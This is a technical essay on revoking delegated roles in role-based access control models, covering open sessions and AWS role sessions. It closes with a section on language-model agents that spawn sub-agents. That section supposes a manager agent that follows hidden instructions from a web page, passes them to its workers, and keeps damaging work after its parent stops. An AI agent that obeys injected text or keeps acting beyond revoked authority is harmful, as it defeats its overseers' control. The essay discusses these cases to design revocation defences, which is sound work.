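Sandhu and colleagues described the same pattern for individual permissions in 1999 but left the answer open. Perhaps Alice's revocation should end both grants to Bob, since both originate with her, or perhaps only the direct one, since Dave made the other at his own discretion.

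In RBDM1, Barka and Sandhu choose the first answer as an exception to their rule that both delegators must revoke, a rule that already conflicts with their statement about several sponsors. The table below shows where the two diverge and compares them with a simpler rule, under which Bob keeps PL1 as long as at least one unbroken line connects him to an original member:

| Event | One unbroken line is enough | General rule with the exception | Losing any sponsor is enough |
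|---|---|---|---|
| Alice revokes Bob | Keeps PL1 through Dave | Loses PL1 | Loses PL1 |
| Dave revokes Bob | Keeps PL1 through Alice | Keeps PL1 through Alice | Loses PL1 |
| Alice revokes Dave | Keeps PL1 through Alice | Unclear | Loses PL1 |
| An officer removes Alice from PL1 | Loses PL1 | Loses PL1 | Loses PL1 |

RBDM1's two statements contradict each other when Dave revokes Bob. The third row is unclear because Barka and Sandhu add that Alice can remove Bob indirectly by revoking Dave. This would end Dave's delegation to Bob but not Alice's own, so it works only if she has already withdrawn hers.

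If Bob loses the role whenever he loses any sponsor, a second delegation gives him no additional permissions and only adds another way to lose it. The same applies if he receives PL1 once as a production engineer and once as a quality engineer, which RBDM1 also permits. He would then lose PL1 if he left either role, even though the other would still make him eligible.

The exception also has a practical weakness. In a model that allowed it, Dave would still be a member of PL1 after Alice revoked Bob, so he could immediately delegate the role to Bob again. To keep Bob out, Alice would have to revoke Dave as well or get him to agree. The simpler rule makes this clear from the start, because Bob remains a member until she does one or the other.

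### Revoking one source at a time

*Delegation in the Role Graph Model* (Wang and Osborn, 2006) presents a procedure that follows the simpler rule. In this model, a delegator makes the recipient's group a subgroup of the delegator's group, so the recipient inherits the delegator's roles. To delegate less, the delegator creates a special role with selected permissions and a separate group for its recipients. The system stores each delegation as a link labelled with the expiry time, the number of remaining delegation steps and any constraints.

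The number of steps falls by one with every delegation, and the procedure uses this to tell different sources apart. In Wang and Osborn's example, users B and C have both delegated to D, D has delegated to E, and E to F. When B revokes D, the system deletes the label 3 between them. It then looks for a 2 on the next link and a 1 on the one after that:

| Link | Steps remaining, before | Steps remaining, after |
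|---|---|---|
| B to D | 3 | Link deleted |
| C to D | 2 | 2 |
| D to E | 2 and 1 | 1 |
| E to F | 1 | Link deleted |

D and E keep their access through C. F loses it because C's delegation did not have enough steps left to reach F.

The method is less reliable if B and C granted the same number of steps, because the link from D to E then has two labels with the same number. Wang and Osborn propose deleting either one, but the labels also contain expiry times. If C's delegation runs until Friday and B's until the end of the month, deleting C's label instead of B's leaves E with access for weeks after B's revocation. Storing the delegator of each step, as DLGT does, would remove the ambiguity. Wang and Osborn mention timestamps as an alternative, and older database systems had revocation algorithms that used them.

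Wang and Osborn also provide a full procedure for removing someone from the middle of a chain. The system deletes the links on both sides of that person, connects the neighbours and renumbers the rest of the chain. They argue that people in the middle often don't want the task, since they have passed it on, and that shorter chains are easier to manage. As in RDM2000's repair, everyone further down gains a delegation step.

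Unlike Zhang and colleagues, Wang and Osborn specify what happens when an administrator removes a delegator from an ordinary role. The system revokes the whole chain that starts from that person. If the administrator removes a recipient, everyone further along the chain loses the delegation. Wang and Osborn don't limit this second rule to the supporting role, so the rule, taken literally, could cause Charlie to lose PL1 because Bob had left an unrelated committee.

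A system-wide setting determines whether revocation cascades when a delegation expires or a constraint is violated. This is easier to administer than RDM2000's choice for each delegation, but it applies the same rule to a project lead's access to confidential designs and a clerk's access to a room calendar.

### A separate role for each delegation

At the same 2006 conference, Joshi and Bertino, in *Fine-grained Role-based Delegation in Presence of the Hybrid Role Hierarchy*, took a different approach. They consider only single-step delegation and create a new role for each one. In the simplest case, Alice's delegation of PL1 to Bob takes three steps:

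1. The system creates an empty role, PL1′.
2. It makes PL1′ senior to PL1, so that PL1′ inherits PL1's permissions.
3. It assigns Bob to PL1′.

To revoke the delegation, the system removes Bob from PL1′, deletes the link to PL1 and then deletes PL1′, which restores the configuration that existed before the delegation. Joshi and Bertino note that an implementation could disable the new elements instead of deleting them. If Dave also delegates PL1 to Bob, the system creates a second new role, so revoking one delegation does not affect the other. The separate roles also make it possible to tell from the session log when Bob was acting on Alice's behalf.

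Joshi and Bertino offer two ways to delegate only part of a role, and they differ when an administrator later changes the role. With blocking, the new role inherits everything except a list of excluded permissions. If an administrator withdraws a permission from PL1, Bob loses it too, and if PL1 gains one, he receives it. With explicit assignment, the system copies selected permissions to the new role. This keeps Bob from receiving sensitive permissions by accident, but a permission withdrawn from PL1 stays in the new role until somebody removes it. Wang and Osborn deal with this case by deleting the permission from the delegation role at the same time.

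The published steps do not connect PL1′ to Alice's own membership in PL1. The system checks her membership when she delegates the role, but if an officer removes her later, PL1′ and Bob's access to it remain. As in URA97, the condition only has to hold when the role is granted. An organisation that wants Barka and Sandhu's second trigger would have to add it.

### Taking back a transferred role

In all the delegations so far, Alice has kept PL1 while Bob used it. She can instead transfer the role to him, which suits a job that only one person should do at a time. Barka and Sandhu call this non-monotonic delegation. Alice cannot use PL1's permissions while Bob has the role, but she can still revoke the delegation and remains responsible for what he does. She regains the role in full when she revokes the delegation or it expires.

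Barka and Sandhu left temporary transfers out of the cases they recommended modelling. They preferred Alice to keep her role so that she could correct Bob's mistakes and take over if he suddenly lost his membership. With a transfer, an event such as Bob losing PE1 could leave the project without a lead. Revoking a transfer therefore has to remove the role from Bob and return it to Alice at the same time.

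The system also has to record that Alice's membership is suspended. If it deleted (Alice, PL1) instead, it would lose the record of who should get the role back. The deletion would also set off the second trigger, because Alice would no longer hold the role Bob's membership derives from, and Bob would lose PL1 as soon as he received it.

In Wang and Osborn's version of transfer, the delegator delegates the role and then leaves it, giving the recipient full control. But Wang and Osborn's rule for removing a delegator from an ordinary role revokes every delegation that starts from that person, so the transfer would need an exception. They also provide no step that returns the role afterwards, so the transfer works better as a permanent handover.

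A hierarchy complicates the suspension. Frank, the director, belongs to PL1 only through DIR, so there is no pair (Frank, PL1) to suspend. If he transfers PL1 to Bob, the system has to either block PL1's permissions for Frank while leaving him DIR's other permissions, or suspend his membership in DIR.

Transfers also leave less choice about whether revocation cascades. Suppose Alice transfers PL1 to Bob, Bob transfers it to Charlie, and Alice then revokes her transfer to Bob. If Charlie keeps the role and Alice regains it, two people hold a role that was meant for one, so the revocation must remove Charlie too. If Bob instead revokes his transfer to Charlie, the role should return to Bob if he still belongs to PE1, and otherwise to Alice. If an officer has removed Alice from PL1 in the meantime, ending the transfer must not restore her membership. The role then has no holder until an administrator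 assigns one.

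## Ending open sessions and checking that the role stays revoked

Revocation deletes a pair from UA, but the system does not necessarily check UA during a running session. Suppose Bob holds PL1 by delegation from Alice and activates it at 9:00. If Alice revokes the delegation at 9:20, UA is updated immediately, but Bob may still be able to approve designs until the system next checks UA.

### Eager and lazy enforcement

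Zhang and colleagues describe two ways to carry out the further removals in a cascading revocation. In the police tree, Cathy delegated PC1 to Mark and Lewis, and John then revokes PL1 from Cathy with cascading. Under eager enforcement, the system searches the delegation paths and immediately removes Mark and Lewis from PC1. Under lazy enforcement, it removes only Cathy at first. When Mark next tries to activate PC1, the system checks every assignment on his path, finds that (Cathy, PL1) is no longer valid, refuses the activation and removes him from the role.

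Zhang and colleagues consider the eager approach difficult in a distributed system because of the computation involved. Their police prototype uses the lazy approach, checking for cascading revocation when a user sets up a session.

In the tree where everyone delegates to ten others, eager enforcement of a cascade from depth 1 makes 110 additional deletions at once. Lazy enforcement makes none, but checking a full path takes three lookups for each of the 10 dependants at depth 2 and four for each of the 100 at depth 3. That is up to 430 lookups if every dependant comes back once, and the system also has to make these lookups when nobody has revoked anything. Lazy enforcement therefore spreads the work over time more than it reduces it. Its main advantage is that John's request can finish without reaching every server.

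The disadvantage is that Mark remains in the records as a member of PC1 until he tries to use the role, which could be months later. In the meantime, he could qualify for another role through a membership that John has already ended, because RDM2000's delegation rule checks whether a recipient belongs to the prerequisite roles but does not check the path behind that membership. To prevent this, the system has to check the path whenever a decision depends on a membership, as well as at activation.

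A second problem arises if John delegates PL1 to Cathy again before Mark next logs in. If the system checks only whether (Cathy, PL1) is currently valid, it will accept Mark's path and give him PC1 back, even though John ordered a cascading revocation. Giving each delegation its own identifier would avoid this, because Mark's path would still refer to the old, revoked delegation.

### The claim about timing attacks

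Zhang and colleagues argue that the delay in lazy enforcement does not allow timing attacks, because the system validates a membership when the user activates the role. They are right about new activations. Mark gains nothing by acting quickly after the revocation, since the system checks his membership before he can use the role.

The argument does not cover a session that is already open. If Mark activated PC1 at 9:00 and John revokes Cathy's role at 9:20, Mark has no reason to activate PC1 again, so the check never runs. RDM2000 decides each request by its Rule 4:

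allow(u, r, p, s) ← active(u, r, s) & in(p, permissions(s))

The rule grants permission p if user u has role r active in session s and p is among the session's permissions. Neither condition refers to UA or to the delegation path, so Mark can keep using PC1 until he logs out.

Eager enforcement has the same gap. It deletes (Mark, PC1) from UA immediately, but Rule 4 does not check UA. Even Cathy, whom John named in his request, keeps PL1 in any session where she has already activated it. Expiry also leaves the gap open, because Rule 10 revokes the assignment when the time runs out but does nothing to the session. The prototype may make this worse by notifying both users of a revocation, since a dishonest recipient who is online then learns of the revocation while the role still works.

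RBDM0 does not include sessions, so it cannot represent the problem of a revoked user continuing to use a role in an open session. In RDM2000, a designer could prevent this by ending the affected sessions at revocation or by adding a membership check to Rule 4. The check would require a path lookup for every request. Checking every few minutes instead would require fewer lookups, but a revoked user could then keep using the role for up to one interval.

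### Open sessions in the ANSI standard

The DeassignUser command in ANSI INCITS 359-2004, the US national standard for RBAC, deletes a user-role pair. The standard makes the treatment of open sessions "an implementation decision" and lists three possibilities. The system can wait for the session to end normally, terminate it, or deactivate the role and let the session continue. If the system waits, Bob can work as project lead until he logs out, and if it terminates the session, he may lose unsaved work under his other roles.

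The formal definition of the same command contains only termination. Yanhong Liu and Scott Stoller's rewrite of the standard's definitions, *Role-Based Access Control: A Simplified Specification*, also formalises only that option. They base this on the constraint that a session may contain a role only if its user is assigned to that role. Waiting for Bob to log out violates this constraint until he does. The standard's access check does not catch the violation because, like Rule 4, it tests only the roles active in the session.

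The formal definition also has a gap when roles form a hierarchy. The standard then lets a user activate a junior role without activating the senior role that gives access to it. But DeassignUser keeps its original form and ends only sessions in which the named role itself is active. Suppose that Bob is assigned to PE1, holds PL1 by delegation, and has four sessions open when the system deletes (Bob, PL1):

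| Active roles | What Bob should be able to use afterwards | Effect of the formal definition |
|---|---|---|
| PL1 | Nothing | Ends the session |
| QE1 | Nothing, since he held QE1 only through PL1 | Leaves the session open |
| PE1 | PE1 | Leaves the session open |
| PL1 and PE1 | PE1 | Ends the session |

The second session is a security failure because Bob can keep working as a quality engineer without being a member of that role. Ending the fourth session is safe but interrupts legitimate work. Deactivating only PL1 would avoid that interruption.

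Liu and Stoller found a simpler fault in the standard. The command for deleting a role calls the session-ending function with one argument instead of two, and DeassignUser has the same error. *A formal validation of the RBAC ANSI 2012 standard using B* later checked the 2012 edition and still found logical errors, ambiguities and violated invariants.

In *A Critique of the ANSI Standard on Role Based Access Control*, Li, Byun and Bertino propose moving sessions from the standard's mandatory core to an optional part. They point to enterprise security systems that manage roles centrally and then set up accounts and groups on many other machines. Users work directly on those machines, so the central system has no sessions. They also report that Trent Jaeger and Jonathon Tidswell objected to an early draft of the standard, partly because it left many issues as implementation decisions without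 giving guidelines.

Three of the standard's original authors replied in *RBAC Standard Rationale* (Ferraiolo, Kuhn and Sandhu, 2007). They defended sessions as the feature that lets users activate only some of their roles, and argued that a central system and the machines it manages together meet the requirement. When a user logs in to one of these machines, the machine creates a local session whose security context includes the user's groups at that time.

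This arrangement poses a risk to revocation whichever side is right about the standard. The central system can delete Bob's membership and update the groups everywhere, but a session that copied its groups at log-in may keep the old ones. Only the machine that runs the session can end it or refresh its groups.

Li and colleagues also want the standard to permit systems in which each session has only one active role. Their reason is least privilege, but the design would also simplify revocation. Ending a session would have the same effect as deactivating its role, and Bob's work as a production engineer would be in a separate session.

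### Closing sessions without a race

Xu, Wijesekera and colleagues (2009) observe in *Towards Session-aware RBAC Administration and Enforcement with XACML* that administrative models, including ARBAC97, lack session management. They propose that when a revocation affects an open session, the system can either act immediately, by ending the session or deactivating the role, or delay the revocation until the user has finished. Delay suits a session that is waiting for a reply from a remote database or undoing a failed transaction, because a sudden stop could leave inconsistent data.

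Both methods need a lock. If the system closes Bob's session and then deletes his membership, he could start a new session between the two steps. If it delays the revocation, he could open a second session while the first is still running. Xu and colleagues therefore lock the affected roles against new activation until the change is complete. They built this into an existing implementation of XACML, a language for writing access policies, and report reasonable performance.

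Their algorithm for removing a user from a role treats that role and all its juniors as affected. For (Bob, PL1), the affected roles include QE1, so the algorithm catches the session that the ANSI definition misses. The affected roles also include PE1, which Bob holds through a separate assignment. Their formal requirement is narrower and fits this case better. It requires action only when a session contains a permission that the user's remaining roles do not provide, so Bob's PE1 session could continue.

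A delayed revocation also needs a deadline, which Xu and colleagues do not include in their rule. Without one, a user who never logs out can postpone the revocation indefinitely.

In September 2024, developers at the OPC Foundation, which maintains a communication standard for industrial equipment, agreed that a server should close a user's sessions when an administrator removes that user. They noted that the text on removing an identity from a role still had to be checked.

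### Role sessions in AWS

Amazon Web Services (AWS), a cloud provider, limits the length of role sessions and lets administrators cut them off, as its *IAM User Guide* documents. An AWS role has no standing members in the RBAC96 sense. A person or program allowed to use the role requests a session and receives temporary credentials, which work until they expire.

A session lasts at least 15 minutes and at most the role's maximum, which an administrator can set between 1 and 12 hours. The default is one hour. The holder can use one role's credentials to open a session in a second role, which AWS calls role chaining. A chained session lasts at most one hour, even if the second role has a higher maximum.

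AWS evaluates a role's permissions at every request, although it does not take back a session's credentials. To revoke sessions, an administrator attaches a policy to the role that denies every action if AWS issued the session's credentials before a stated time. This blocks all the role's earlier sessions, including those of people who have done nothing wrong. Anyone who still has the right to use the role can open a new session, so the administrator must also withdraw that right from the person concerned.

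The policy applies to sessions of one role. If Bob has used the Lead role to open a session in the Deploy role, blocking older Lead sessions does not affect his Deploy session, which has its own credentials and issue time.

The following timeline assumes that Lead and Deploy sessions last up to an hour, that Bob can reach Deploy only through Lead, and that every policy change takes one minute to reach all of AWS. The administrator acts at minute 0. The figures are the latest minutes at which Bob could still use each role if he reacts as quickly as possible:

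| Action at minute 0 | Last use of Lead | Last use of Deploy |
|---|---|---|
| Withdraw Bob's right to open Lead sessions | 61 | 121 |
| Also block sessions of both roles issued before minute 0 | 61 | 121 |
| Instead block only Lead sessions issued before minute 2 | 1 | 61 |
| Instead block sessions of both roles issued before minute 2 | 1 | 1 |

In the first row, Bob opens a new Lead session just before his right disappears at minute 1. That session lasts until minute 61, and he opens a Deploy session just before it ends. With a 12-hour maximum for Lead, the Lead session would end at minute 721 and the Deploy session at minute 781. If Deploy sessions could open Lead sessions, he could renew his access indefinitely.

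The measure in the second row stops the sessions Bob already had, but he can keep using Lead if he opens a new session half a minute after the order, because that session is issued after the cut-off. Setting the cut-off slightly in the future solves this but briefly interrupts everyone else. The AWS console sets it about 30 seconds ahead when it creates the policy. The administrator must also follow the chain, as the third row shows, because Bob can open a Deploy session just before he loses Lead and keep it for an hour.

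### Freezing new assignments

Ending every session doesn't guarantee that the user stays out of the role. In URA97, UA keeps no record that Bob's role was revoked, so another officer may assign it to him again without knowing this.

An officer can prevent this by putting Bob in EF, the frozen role that Sandhu and colleagues suggest. For example, one can_assign entry lets a project security officer assign members of ED to project roles. Its condition changes from ED to ED ∧ ¬EF, so it covers only members of ED who are not in EF.

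A project security officer whose range of revocation includes EF can lift the freeze by removing Bob from EF, and can then reassign him. EF should therefore be outside the ranges of the officers it restrains. It must also have no ordinary role senior to it, because members of that role would be implicit members of EF and would be frozen by accident.

URA97's entries apply only to assignments by administrators, so Dave could still delegate PL1 to Bob the next day. To prevent this, a system that also allows delegation needs the same condition in can_delegate. RDM2000 permits this because its prerequisite conditions can exclude members of a role.

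### Whether the user can get the role back

User-role reachability is the general problem of deciding whether any sequence of permitted steps can make a particular user a member of a particular role, given the current assignments, the rules for assigning and revoking, and a set of administrators who may act. A revocation is lasting with respect to those administrators if no such sequence exists.

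Tripunitara and Li, in *A Theory for Comparing the Expressive Power of Access Control Models*, treat this as part of a broader security analysis, in which they ask whether a statement is true in some reachable state or in every reachable state. For example, they ask whether an untrusted user can ever read a file and whether an administrator always has access to a configuration file. For revocation, the statement to test is that Bob belongs to PL1, which should be true in no reachable state.

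Suppose Dorothy, the department security officer, has removed Bob from PL1 and left him in ED and QE1. She won't reinstate him, but two other officers can still act. One is the project security officer (PSO1). The other is a quality security officer (QSO), added here for the example. They have three rules:

| Officer | Bob must belong to | Bob must not belong to | Role the officer may assign |
|---|---|---|---|
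| PSO1 | ED | QE1 | PE1 |
| QSO | ED | — | QE1 |
| PSO1 | PE1 and QE1 | — | PL1 |

The two PSO1 rules come from Sandhu and colleagues' sample entries. To regain PL1, Bob needs both PE1 and QE1. He already has QE1, which stops PSO1 from giving him PE1. So if nobody can revoke anything, he cannot get back into PL1.

PSO1's range of revocation, however, includes QE1, and this opens a route:

1. PSO1 removes Bob from QE1.
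2. PSO1 assigns him to PE1, since he is no longer in QE1.
3. QSO assigns him to QE1.
4. PSO1 assigns him to PL1.

Each step follows the rules, and neither officer has to know that Dorothy removed Bob. The other steps depend on a revocation, which on its own would have looked like a further reduction of his access. Adding ¬EF to the third rule and putting Bob in EF would block this sequence, provided that neither officer can remove him from EF.

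The order of steps matters even without revocation. If Bob had started with only ED, PSO1 could have assigned him to PE1 first, and QSO could then have added QE1. If QSO had acted first, PSO1 could not have assigned him to PE1. An administrator who sees one order fail may therefore be wrong to conclude that the user cannot get the role.

### How hard it is to find out

With three rules, a person can work out the answer by hand. In general, a user can hold any combination of n roles, so there are 2ⁿ possible sets of explicit memberships. That is 2,048 sets for the engineering department's 11 roles and more than 10³⁰ for 100 roles.

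Ninghui Li and Mahesh Tripunitara's *Security Analysis in Role-Based Access Control* (2006) identified two classes of problems in this kind of analysis for which most questions have efficient algorithms. Amit Sasturkar, Ping Yang and colleagues proved in *Policy Analysis for Administrative Role Based Access Control* (2006) that reachability is PSPACE-complete in general, as did Somesh Jha, Ninghui Li and colleagues in *Towards Formal Verification of Role-Based Access Control Policies* (2008). PSPACE-complete problems are the hardest that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, and no known method solves all of them in a reasonable time.

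Two features of the rules largely determine the difficulty. One is whether a rule can require that the user not belong to some role, and the other is whether administrators can revoke:

| Conditions in the rules | Revocation forbidden | Revocation allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Only required roles | Polynomial time | Polynomial time |
| Required and excluded roles | NP-complete | PSPACE-complete |

If conditions only require the user to hold certain roles, gaining a role never blocks a later step and losing one never helps, so the analyst can keep adding every role whose condition the user meets until nothing changes. With n roles, this takes at most n rounds. If the user still lacks the revoked role at that point, no sequence of steps can restore it.

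When some roles exclude others, the order of assignments can matter. For example, Bob may be able to join either PE1 or QE1 first, but only one order leads to PL1. Without revocation, a successful sequence contains at most n assignments, so it is easy to check. Finding one may require trying a great many combinations, which is typical of NP-complete problems. With revocation, the user can gain and lose the same role repeatedly, so the shortest successful sequence may be exponentially long.

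Forbidding revocation would thus make the analysis easier but defeat its purpose. It is more practical to limit excluded roles to a few important cases. EF adds little difficulty if only one trusted officer can change its membership and the analysis assumes that this officer won't act. Bob's membership in EF is then fixed, and the analyst can discard every rule that excludes members of EF.

These results describe the worst case, and several tools handle large policies by ignoring irrelevant parts. Mohawk, which Karthick Jayaraman and colleagues presented in *Automatic Error Finding in Access-Control Policies* (2011), starts with the roles and rules most closely related to the target and adds others only if it finds no route. VAC, by Anna Lisa Ferrara and colleagues (2014), removes irrelevant roles and rules and translates the rest into a program that software verifiers can examine. Cree,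 a newer tool by Jonathan Shahen, Jianwei Niu and Mahesh Tripunitara, analyses policies whose rules also depend on time.

An analysis misses any route that depends on a rule it omits, so one that covers can_assign and can_revoke but not can_delegate would miss the route through Dave. The analysis also has to be repeated when an administrator changes a rule or the role hierarchy, since either change can open a new route.

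### Checks after a revocation

An administrator who has revoked PL1 from Bob can check the result as follows:

- **Membership:** UA contains neither (Bob, PL1) nor a pair that places him in a role senior to PL1.
- **Dependants:** If the revocation was cascading, no current membership has Bob's revoked assignment on its delegation path, including memberships that lazy enforcement has not yet removed.
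- **New sessions:** The system refuses when Bob tries to activate PL1 or a junior role that he held only through it.
- **Open sessions:** A request from a session that was already open fails. DISA's *Application Security and Development Security Technical Implementation Guide* (2025), written for US defence systems, has a similar test for deleted accounts. The tester deletes a test account while its sessions are active and verifies that they end. For a role, the tester should remove the membership and keep the account.
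- **Chained sessions:** Credentials that Bob obtained through PL1 for other roles no longer work.
- **Last use:** The log contains no permitted request under the revoked membership after the latest time that the system's design allows.
- **Return routes:** No sequence of assignments, revocations and delegations by the remaining administrators and members gives Bob the role again, unless someone with the authority to reinstate him decides to do so.

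## Fitting agents that spawn agents into the role models

The delegations described so far are between people, who usually remain reachable after delegating a role. A software agent built on a language model can start other agents to do parts of its work, and those agents can start more. Each spawned agent needs some access, and someone must be able to revoke it. How the revocation rules apply depends on which element of the models a spawned agent corresponds to.

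The models differ on whether an agent can be a user. In ARBAC97, Sandhu and colleagues define a user as a human being or an autonomous agent. Barka and Sandhu use the same definition in their framework paper, but users in RBDM0 are human beings. Zhang and colleagues note that the concept could extend to agents, machines and networks, but they limit it to humans in RDM2000 for simplicity. None of these papers considers agents that start other agents, so the results below are inferences from the models' definitions.

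### Three ways to represent a spawned agent

Suppose an officer assigns a root agent to PE1, the production engineer role, and the root agent starts a helper.

The helper can be a new user. The system gives it its own identity and the root agent delegates PE1 to it, so UA contains a separate pair for each agent. Recent work on agent security favours this arrangement. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) argues that every agent should have an identity distinct from its parent's, and that the program coordinating the agents should issue that identity, along with limited permissions, when the agent is spawned. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, recommends an identifier for each running instance, so that otherwise identical sub-agents can be told apart in logs.

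The helper can instead be another session of the root agent. UA then contains only the root agent's pair. The coding agent OpenCode comes close to this design. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a source-code study of eleven coding agents, reports that OpenCode's sub-agents are child sessions that run the same program loop and store their parent's identifier. But an OpenCode child inherits only its parent's deny rules, and RBAC96 has no deny rules.

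The root agent can open a helper's session with only the junior role E1 active, but this does not by itself confine the helper to E1. RBAC96 lets a user activate more roles during a session, and the helper acts as that user, so it could activate PE1 itself unless the system adds a rule against it.

Third, the root agent may give the helper a copy of its own credential, such as an access key. UA again contains one pair, and the system cannot distinguish the two agents. An agent that runs with its owner's full authority and starts helpers under the same account produces much the same result. *Ring-0 by Default* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested three widely used coding agents and found that sub-agents inherit their parent's permissions.

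### Registering a new agent

If the helper is a new user, the system can revoke its role individually, but RBDM0 would not allow the delegation. Each entry (a, b) in RBDM0's can-delegate relation lets an original member of role a delegate that role to an original member of a different role b. A newly started agent belongs to no role, so no entry covers it.

Copying the root agent's memberships to the helper does not solve this. The helper would then be an original member of PE1, and Barka and Sandhu rule out delegation between members of the same role because they consider it meaningless. The helper's membership would not come from a delegation, so only an administrator could revoke it.

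RDM2000 is more permissive because an entry in its can_delegate relation may leave the prerequisite condition empty, which lets the delegator choose any user. But a helper agent must first be a user, and URA97 treats creating and deleting users as a centralised task outside the model. For employees, that task is part of hiring, whereas an agent may need 15 helpers within seconds and for only ten minutes.

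The smallest repair is to give every registered agent a base role, here called AG. It resembles E in the engineering department, the role to which all employees belong. A registration service creates the new user and assigns it to AG. In URA97's terms, the service has an administrative role with one can_assign entry, whose condition is always true and whose range contains only AG. The helper is then an original member of AG, so the entry (PE1, AG) permits the delegation in RBDM0. In RDM2000, (PE1, AG, 2) permits it and allows one further delegation step.

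AG should have no permissions and be outside the role hierarchy. If PE1 were senior to AG, every human production engineer would be an implicit member of AG and would count as an agent. Reusing E would be worse, because ARBAC97's sample entries let a senior security officer assign any member of E to the engineering department, a rule the organisation wrote for employees.

The main drawback of the repair is that the prerequisite condition no longer excludes any agent. When Alice may delegate only to members of E1, she cannot delegate to people who are not engineers on her project. Every agent belongs to AG, however, so the root agent could delegate PE1 to an agent that another department had started. Separate base roles for each project would restore some of the restriction, but the registration service would then have to establish which project a new agent belongs to, and its only evidence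 may be what the parent reports.

The service also has to handle far more users than a personnel office does. A task with 15 helpers that runs 1,000 times a day creates 15,000 users a day, and the service has to delete them all. If the service is down, no agent can start a helper. If it accepts every request, a faulty agent can register helpers without limit.

Even with a base role, an agent can pass on only roles that an administrator has already defined. *Agent-Native Applications* points out that a parent may decide on a helper's task at run time, so the system cannot rely solely on static role assignment. If the helper needs to read one design file, and E1 is the least powerful role that allows this, the helper receives all of E1's permissions.

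### One role with 16 holders

With the base role in place, a single example can go through all the rules. An officer assigns a root agent to PE1 so that it can revise a design with three subsystems, each made up of four components. The root agent starts a manager for each subsystem and delegates PE1 to all three. Each manager starts a worker for each component and delegates PE1 again:

```
Root                              depth 0
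├── M1                            depth 1
│   └── W1, W2, W3, W4            depth 2
├── M2                            depth 1
│   └── W5, W6, W7, W8            depth 2
└── M3                            depth 1
    └── W9, W10, W11, W12         depth 2
```

This gives 1 + 3 + 12 = 16 agents with the role. RDM2000 can record the whole tree. RBDM0 allows delegation only to depth 1, because recipients cannot delegate. The root agent could delegate to all 15 others directly, but then the record would not show which workers belong to which manager.

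The number of memberships that a revocation ends depends on the agent and on the cascade:

| First agent to lose PE1 | Memberships ended without a cascade | Memberships ended with a cascade |
|---|---|---|
| W1 | 1 | 1 |
| M1 | 1 | 5 |
| Root | 1 | 16 |

Suppose M1 has read a web page containing hidden instructions and has started to follow them. It may have passed them to its workers in their task descriptions. Revoking only M1's membership leaves four suspect agents with the role, while a cascade removes all five and lets the other 11 continue.

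A non-cascading revocation can also lead to more holders than before. If the root agent takes over M1's delegations, W1 to W4 move up to depth 1 and may be able to delegate in turn. If each of them delegates to four new helpers, the tree grows from 15 holders to 31.

If URA97's rule for administrators' grants were applied to delegations, removing the root agent would leave the other 15 agents in the role, whereas the cascade in Barka and Sandhu's framework paper would end all 16 memberships.

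The framework's rule suits agents better, because the root agent's delegations served only its own task. If an officer removes the root agent because the task is finished or has gone wrong, the other agents no longer need to be production engineers.

The exception is a root agent that fails while its workers are doing useful work. For this case, *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) proposes that revoking an agent's authority should cut off all its descendants, including any that are offline at the time and come back later. A descendant could continue only if an independent authority issued a new grant. In the role models, an officer would do this by replacing a worker's delegated membership with an original one.

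Barka and Sandhu's rule about the supporting role is also useful here. AG is the supporting role of every agent in the tree except the root, which has PE1 by assignment. If the registration service removes M1 from AG, M1 and its four workers lose PE1. Removing an agent from AG therefore withdraws all its delegated roles in one step. Under URA97 it would withdraw none, because URA97 checks prerequisite conditions only at assignment.

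### How the number of holders grows

If every agent at depths 0 and 1 starts w helpers, the tree has 1 + w + w² holders. The maximum depth is 2 in every row of this table:

| Helpers per agent | Holders | Removed by revoking one manager with a cascade | Left after removing only the root |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7 | 3 | 6 |
| 4 | 21 | 5 | 20 |
| 10 | 111 | 11 | 110 |
| 50 | 2,551 | 51 | 2,550 |
| 100 | 10,101 | 101 | 10,100 |

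Doubling the width roughly quadruples the number of holders once the tree is wide. People rarely delegate a role to 100 colleagues, so a depth limit restrains them fairly well, but an agent can start 100 helpers with one program loop. Reid and colleagues therefore recommend that the platform cap the number of sub-agents running at once and the resources they use.

Adding holders to a role can also increase the total that the role allows. In Zhu and Wang's example, an agent may spend up to 100 units. If the system copies this authority to two successors, together they can spend 200. Sixteen holders of the same role could spend 1,600.

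Two proposals keep the total constant. Zhu and Wang's protocol divides an agent's unspent budget among its successors and retires the agent. *L3M* (2026), a design for agents that extend themselves, leaves the parent running. The parent lends each child part of its allowance and gets the loan back when the child retires. The system refuses any loan larger than what the parent has left. RBAC96 cannot express either method, because PA records only whether a role has a permission, not how much of it each member may use.

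### When the parent has already stopped

Agents often finish before their helpers do. Suppose M1 hands out its four components and stops, and W1 then starts damaging the design. Under the grant-dependent rule, only M1 may revoke W1's role. RDM2000's Rule 6 also requires the delegator to have the relevant role active in a session, and a stopped process has no session. M1 therefore cannot revoke the role and, unlike an absent colleague, will not return to do so later.

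Starting a new copy of M1 would not help if the copy registers as a new user. Zhu and Wang require a new identity even when the restored program is identical to the old one, because otherwise an agent could regain revoked authority. Their precaution is sound, but in a grant-dependent system it means that W1 permanently loses its delegator.

While M1 remains in the records, the root agent can still revoke M1's membership with a cascade, which removes W1 but also W2, W3 and W4. If the system deletes M1 as soon as the process stops, the root agent loses this option too, because RDM2000's delegation relation may link only current assignments. Before deleting M1, the system would have to revoke M1's delegations or transfer them to the root agent.

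Bob, a human production engineer by assignment, could step in under one of the grant-independent rules:

| Who may revoke | Able to remove W1 after M1 stops | Able to remove W1 after the root stops too |
|---|---|---|
| Only the delegator | Nobody | Nobody |
| Anyone earlier in the delegation path | Root | Nobody |
| Any original member of PE1 | Root and Bob | Bob |

RBDM0's rule is the only one of the three that still works after the whole upper part of the tree has stopped, and it does so only if at least one original member outlasts the task. If an organisation creates a special role for agents and assigns only the root agent to it, the last row also ends in "Nobody".

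Under the same rule, the root agent, as an original member of PE1, could remove a person such as Dan if Bob had delegated the role to him. An organisation can avoid this by having Bob delegate PE1 to the root agent, which makes the agent a delegated member. The tree then starts with a person and needs a depth limit of 3. L3M also starts from a human's grant, which no agent can alter.

### Shared sessions and copied credentials

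All the results so far assume that each agent is a separate user. The other two representations leave less to revoke:

| Representation of the 16 agents | Pairs in UA | How to withdraw PE1 from M1 alone |
|---|---|---|
| Separate users | 16 | Delete (M1, PE1) |
| Sessions of the root agent | 1 | End M1's session |
| Copies of the root agent's credential | 1 | Not possible |

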